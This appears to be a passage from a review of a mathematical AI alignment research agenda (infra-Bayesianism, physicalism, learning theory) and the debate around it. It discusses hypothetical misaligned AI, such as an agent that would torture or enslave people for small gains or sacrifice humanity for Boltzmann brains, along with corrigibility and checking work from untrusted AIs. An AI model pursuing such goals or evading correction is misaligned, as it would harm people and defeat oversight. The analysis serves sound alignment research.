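The critic found mainly definitions, theory-building and conjectures in the pages of formulas, which he had at first assumed solved most of the problems they were introduced with. He rarely found a desirable property that had been proved for infra-Bayesian agents but couldn't be proved for AIXI. He added that the output was impressive for two people working for a few years on hard problems.

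He went through AIXI's faults one at a time:

- **Computing cost.** Infra-Bayesianism didn't try to reduce it. A prior broad enough for a general agent would still make learning very slow.
- **Traps.** He thought these were AIXI's most serious fault as a model of a real agent. Under some priors AIXI repeats one action forever, because it suspects every other action of being fatal and never dares to check. Under others it tries everything and soon dies.
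- **Nonrealizability.** He judged infra-Bayesianism an improvement on classical learning theory, but he couldn't tell how large an improvement, or how to take it further.
- **Newcomb-like problems.** Here he thought the theory did well.

He wrote that Kosoy had only unexplored ideas for handling traps. This understates the agenda's progress, because her 2019 theorem on delegating to an adviser already covered some traps. But the theorem is separate from infra-Bayesianism, as he said any solution would have to be.

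A reader of the 2023 status article was more hopeful about traps. Animals evolve a fear of cliff edges because some of their ancestors fell off. The reader argued that humans can do better by finding an easy experiment that tests a theory about a danger without exposing them to it, such as poking an unfamiliar object with a stick. The reader acknowledged that this works only where the world is regular enough for a harmless test to reveal a harmful outcome. It can't help in Kosoy's example with actions A and B, where the only available test is to make the irreversible choice.

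In the comments on the review, one reader objected to the Newcomb result. He thought the Nirvana trick, which gives the agent infinite reward if a prediction is wrong, merely returned the answer the theorist had put in. He cited the failure on the transparent-box version, which Thomas Larsen had explained in *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*, a May 2022 post.

Kosoy answered that the critic was considering agents who already know the rules of the game. An ordinary learning agent can work out what to do in the original Newcomb problem by repeating it, but in some related games it fails to reach the best reward however often it plays. An infra-Bayesian agent provably reaches that reward, provided the game doesn't depend on what the agent would do in situations that never occur. This is at least one example of the kind of result the critic said was missing.

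She also defended the failure on the transparent-box game. A learner has to drop a hypothesis when it sees something the hypothesis rules out, but winning this game would require it to keep acting on that hypothesis. She suspected that someone could prove no learner can do both. The reader still expected more of learning agents, and nobody has published such a proof, so the disagreement has not changed since 2023.

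### Physicalism and the ice cream

The critic had the most mixed feelings about infra-Bayesian physicalism, the framework in which hypotheses describe which computations the universe runs. He thought its questions were more relevant to alignment than the others. He was also encouraged that a theory designed to repair Occam's razor turned out to address the quite different problem of what happens to an AI's goals when its picture of the world changes. For example, an AI might learn to care about humans while it understands the world in terms of people, trees and stones, then read a chemistry textbook and find only atoms. Its goals would no longer refer to anything in its picture of the world, or it would translate them badly. If its goals were about computations instead, they would keep their meaning.

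He didn't expect a real AI to break down in this way. Kosoy replied that fear of a breakdown wasn't her main reason for studying the problem either. If people can't say what an agent's goals are about, they don't yet know what kind of mathematical object a goal is, and they need to know this before they can discuss whether an AI's goals match their own.

His philosophical objection was to the idea that everything valuable is a computation. A physicalist agent would see nothing wrong with simulating a person's life one moment at a time, with a thousand years between moments, or even with some moments out of order. He wasn't sure the idea was false, but most people would reject it, and he didn't want to build it into an AI that might take over the world.

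His most serious objection was to the monotonicity principle, which prevented such agents from counting any computation as bad. The agent would create Hell in exchange for an ice cream, because the ice cream has positive value and the torment has none. The best defence he had heard was that the universe is probably finite, so creating Hell leaves less room for Heaven. But the agent might still enslave everyone on Earth to begin colonising space slightly sooner, or have people tortured so that others could have the new and valuable experience of rescuing them. He wrote that he would rather have an AI that killed everyone to make paperclips than one that couldn't regard anything as worse than non-existence. He called physicalism a failed framework and, for the same reason, didn't look closely at Physicalist Superimitation, the alignment method built on it.

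One commenter agreed about monotonicity and added that defending an AI against simulation arguments was hopeless in general, because if the AI really is in a simulation run by a superintelligence, nobody else can stop that superintelligence from interfering. The point about interference is correct but misses the purpose of the framework, which is to stop an AI in the real world from wrongly concluding that it is in a simulation. The critic gave a better reason for caution, noting that physicalism blocks one argument for living in a simulation and that few people had looked for others.

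### Should an AI pursue its user's values at all?

The critic's last objection would apply even if the mathematics were fixed. He distrusted every AI that works out what someone wants and then maximises it, because he worried about what it would do after an unexpected discovery. His example was Boltzmann brains, conscious minds that might form by chance from random particles long after the stars have gone out. An AI that decided these brains mattered might sacrifice everyone alive for their sake. He wanted an AI with modest, short-term goals that would report its discovery and let people decide what to do.

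Kosoy had answered such worries in conversation with physical arguments, for example that quantum mechanics doesn't seem to allow Boltzmann brains, but she didn't propose to rely on them. She thought both these arguments and the objections might be entirely wrong, and that working out the mathematics would settle more than philosophical debate while understanding was still so shallow. The critic found this reasonable but doubted that anyone would ever understand such questions well enough for him to trust switching the AI on.

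Both positions have drawbacks. A proof covers only the discoveries that its model of the world can represent, and the critic was worried about ones that nobody has imagined. An AI that asks first would give people a chance to react to these. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of willingness to be corrected, and Kosoy doubts that one exists. Her later results are about learning and prediction, so they haven't helped resolve this dispute.

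### The objections in 2026

The critic ended by hoping someone would write a follow-up in a year or two. He wanted to know whether the agenda had more results that felt like satisfactory answers, whether people understood performance guarantees better, and whether physicalism had got rid of monotonicity. The table lists his objections alongside the agenda's later work.

| Objection in February 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
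|---|---|
| Few proven properties | Largely met, by regret bounds for infra-Bayesian learners |
| No attention to computing cost | Partly met: efficient predictors exist for regular sequences, but infra-Bayesian learners are still slow |
| No infra-Bayesian treatment of traps | Not met, though researchers outside the agenda have proved theorems about asking for help |
| Unclear benefit when no hypothesis is exactly true | Partly met: there is a measure of which hypothesis classes an agent can learn, but no class both rich and efficient |
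| Only preliminary results on games | Mostly unmet: cooperation is still a conjecture |
| Monotonicity | Largely met in 2025, at an unknown cost to learning |
| Forbidding and hard-to-read mathematics | Partly met, by a new introduction and recorded lectures |
| Real AIs won't resemble the ideal | Open |
| An AI shouldn't maximise inferred values | Open |

His complaint about missing theorems was fair when he made it but is now out of date. The two objections about real AI systems remain as strong as before.

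He also advised newcomers to try the problems themselves before reading Kosoy's theory, because he saw little evidence that her approach was better than another clever person's guess. Kosoy thought this was reasonable for some people, but wanted them to study statistical learning theory and the mathematics of description length first, and to compare their answers with everyone else's afterwards. She wrote that too many people in alignment propose ideas that others have already discussed twenty times. The regret bounds have since weakened his argument, because a newcomer with a rival framework would now have to match them.

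### Shorter verdicts

Other researchers have engaged with the agenda without reviewing it at such length. Steven Byrnes, who doubted in his September 2021 explainer that anyone could prove a regret bound for a powerful AI, also read a draft of the 2023 status article, as did John Wentworth, another theorist of agents. The LessWrong index page *Infra-Bayesianism* lists Wentworth's May 2023 announcement of the result of a contest to explain the theory in the language of game theory. Since he offered a prize for this, Wentworth presumably thinks the original is worth reading but hard to use.

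LessWrong's readers ranked the status article moderately well. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* lists it 47th of 214 posts, just inside the fifty or so that the site features prominently, and Kosoy's reading list 118th. The article's mathematics alone doesn't explain why it finished below the leaders, because Wentworth's *Natural Latents: The Math* came 17th. Voters didn't have to check any theorems, so the ranking is better evidence about the article than about the research.

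Several short reviews also appear under *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. One reviewer called the agenda underrated and expected its status to rise. This reviewer had referred colleagues in mathematics to the article and returned to it several times. Another called the agenda "very promising" and wanted researchers to combine it with more practical work, such as methods for supervising AIs more capable than their supervisors.

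The longest favourable review came from Ogren, who disclosed that he is married to Kosoy. He argued that the agenda could be valuable even if nobody finishes it, because it can expose dangers that other researchers have missed and give them tools to use separately. He thought this much more likely than a provably aligned AI, though less valuable. Their marriage makes his enthusiasm weak evidence, but his argument doesn't depend on who makes it. So far there is more evidence that the agenda exposes dangers, such as the simulation attack, than that it provides tools. No AI developer is known to use any part of Physicalist Superimitation.

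The annual surveys of alignment research cover more ground in much less depth. The first two, from November 2023 and December 2024, link to Kosoy's status article. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025) gives the agenda its own entry. Its compilers say that they aren't specialists in almost any of the areas they cover and that they spent about two hours on each entry. That is enough time to establish that a programme is active and what it is for, but not to assess a proof. They credit the LTA with six papers, compared with ten for research on natural abstractions, the concepts that different minds might share.

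Descriptions of the work have become broader. An early summary of the infra-Bayesianism sequence described it as a formal way to make decisions when the agent knows nothing about part of its environment. The 2025 survey describes the agenda's aim as a mathematical theory of intelligent agents that covers both humans and the AIs people want. Kosoy complained in 2023 that readers often mistook infra-Bayesianism for the whole agenda, so the later description is more accurate. It also makes the agenda harder to judge, because success at infra-Bayesianism would no longer count as success overall.

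### Does learning theory fit deep learning?

Critics also doubt that the methods of classical learning theory, the broader tradition Kosoy works in, are of much use for understanding AI systems built from neural networks, because the theory has struggled to explain why those networks work.

The best-known classical bounds depend on a model's *VC dimension*, the largest number of examples that the model could label in every possible way. If the dimension is $d$ and the model learns from $n$ examples, its error rate on new examples exceeds its error rate on the training examples by at most about $\sqrt{d/n}$, ignoring constants. A network that can memorise any labels for its million training images has a VC dimension of at least a million, so the bound is at least 1. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no information. *Papers 2023*, an economist's reading notes, makes the same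 point about modern networks in general. They fit their training data perfectly and do well on new data, but the standard bounds are typically uninformative.

In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet, a mathematician, calls this a problem for what one might call classical theory. He works on singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe and his students developed over about 20 years. Its assumptions are weak enough to cover neural networks.

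Vinayak Pathak has said that critics attack a straw man when they claim, as they often do, that classical theory counts a model's parameters. VC theory counts the different behaviours the model can produce, which may be far fewer. He is right about the theory, but this doesn't make the bound useful for a network that can memorise anything, because such a network can produce every possible behaviour on its training data.

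A better reply is that classical theory also contains bounds based on simplicity. Before training, fix a code that gives every possible function a description in bits. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every function with a description of $K$ bits satisfies

$$\text{error on new examples}\le\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This bound depends on the function the network has learned, not on every function it could have learned. With a million training examples and 99% confidence, a function that can be described in 10,000 bits has an error rate on new examples at most 6 percentage points above its training error. A function that needs ten million bits gets no useful guarantee. The same network could therefore have an excellent bound after learning a real pattern and no useful one after memorising random labels, as one would expect.

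Pathak also suspects that the preference for simple solutions comes from Bayesian learning in general and would appear in any model with many solutions of varying complexity. If he is right, it makes sense to study the preference itself, as Kosoy does, without the details of networks. Kosoy cites singular learning theory as a promising way to find the prior that networks implicitly use. The LessWrong reviewer who called the agenda underrated saw possible links between that theory and her search for a compositional language.

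The criticism applies to some of the agenda's results more than others. The bound for robust Markov decision processes grows with the number of states, and for any realistic number it would be as uninformative as the VC bound for a large network. The mistake bounds in Kosoy's 2026 papers avoid this problem because they depend on the complexity of the actual sequence. But they cover only sequences without noise, and nobody has shown that what a large transformer learns is simple by her measures.

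### Can the work arrive in time?

In 2023 Kosoy found it much harder to say whether the agenda would lead to a solution in time than whether it would lead to one at all. Her critic expected that a solution would not arrive in time. Since then, forecasters have come to expect advanced AI much sooner. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Its forecasters give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

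Kosoy's alignment method is still informal, and she plans to work on the foundations first. If the forecast is right, she and a few colleagues have about a year for both the foundations and the method. She once wrote, optimistically, that people would more likely than not have a pretty good theory of deep learning within a decade, which is still much longer than a year. The forecasters have just revised their dates sharply, so they could easily be wrong by several years, but at the agenda's pace from 2019 to 2025, several more years wouldn't be enough either.

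*On Developing a Mathematical Theory of Interpretability* argues that finding correct statements and then correct proofs takes so long that engineers change their methods while the theorists are still working. This would affect Kosoy's theorems less than a theory of one kind of network, because the theorems don't assume any particular design. But it would still make them hard to connect to the systems that companies are using by then.

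The agenda therefore has a chance on these timelines only if AI does much of the work. The LessWrong reviewer who called it underrated made this argument before the forecasts shortened. The reviewer wrote that it is fashionable to talk about automating alignment research, but asked who was thinking hard about what the automated researchers should do, and suggested that Kosoy's problems might be a large part of the answer. A sceptic replied that the agenda was "aesthetically nice", but that safety theory based on AIXI was overrated as a way to reduce existential risk, compared with agendas that rely on automating research. Two people asked the sceptic for details or for examples of better agendas, and apparently got no answer.

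Both reviewers wanted to automate research, but they disagreed about whether automated researchers should work on theory or on existing systems.

Progress in automated mathematics has strengthened the reviewer's case. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and in October published solutions or progress on 372 of them, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). The agenda has open questions of the same type, such as whether planning with traps is merely NP-hard or harder. A model might settle some of these in days, and even a one-in-eleven success rate would make trying worthwhile when an attempt takes one prompt.

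But even with all these answers, the agenda could still lack its most important parts, such as a definition of regret for physicalist agents or a rule for identifying the user. Supplying those parts mostly means choosing the right definitions, and current models seem to be worse at that. When Epoch AI tested six recent models on its own research tasks (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026), the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and have trouble picking out the key findings. Kosoy still supplies the core ideas for the papers that models help her write.

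Fast proofs help with definitions because researchers often discover that a definition is wrong when they try to prove something with it. For example, readers refuted Kosoy's conjecture about inferring an agent's utility function only after she had published it. An AI could have tried to refute the conjecture and any repairs before then, which would have left her more time to look for the right statement. AI should therefore greatly reduce the time spent on proofs, the easier part of the agenda, and somewhat reduce the time spent on definitions, which are harder.

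The agenda's research is also safer than most to hand to AIs that people don't fully trust, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line, even if the AI that found it was dishonest. Experiments and essays on safety can't be checked this way. But if an AI proposes a definition of "aligned" and then proves that some design meets it, a person still has to judge whether the definition captures what people want, and very few people know this theory well enough to do that.
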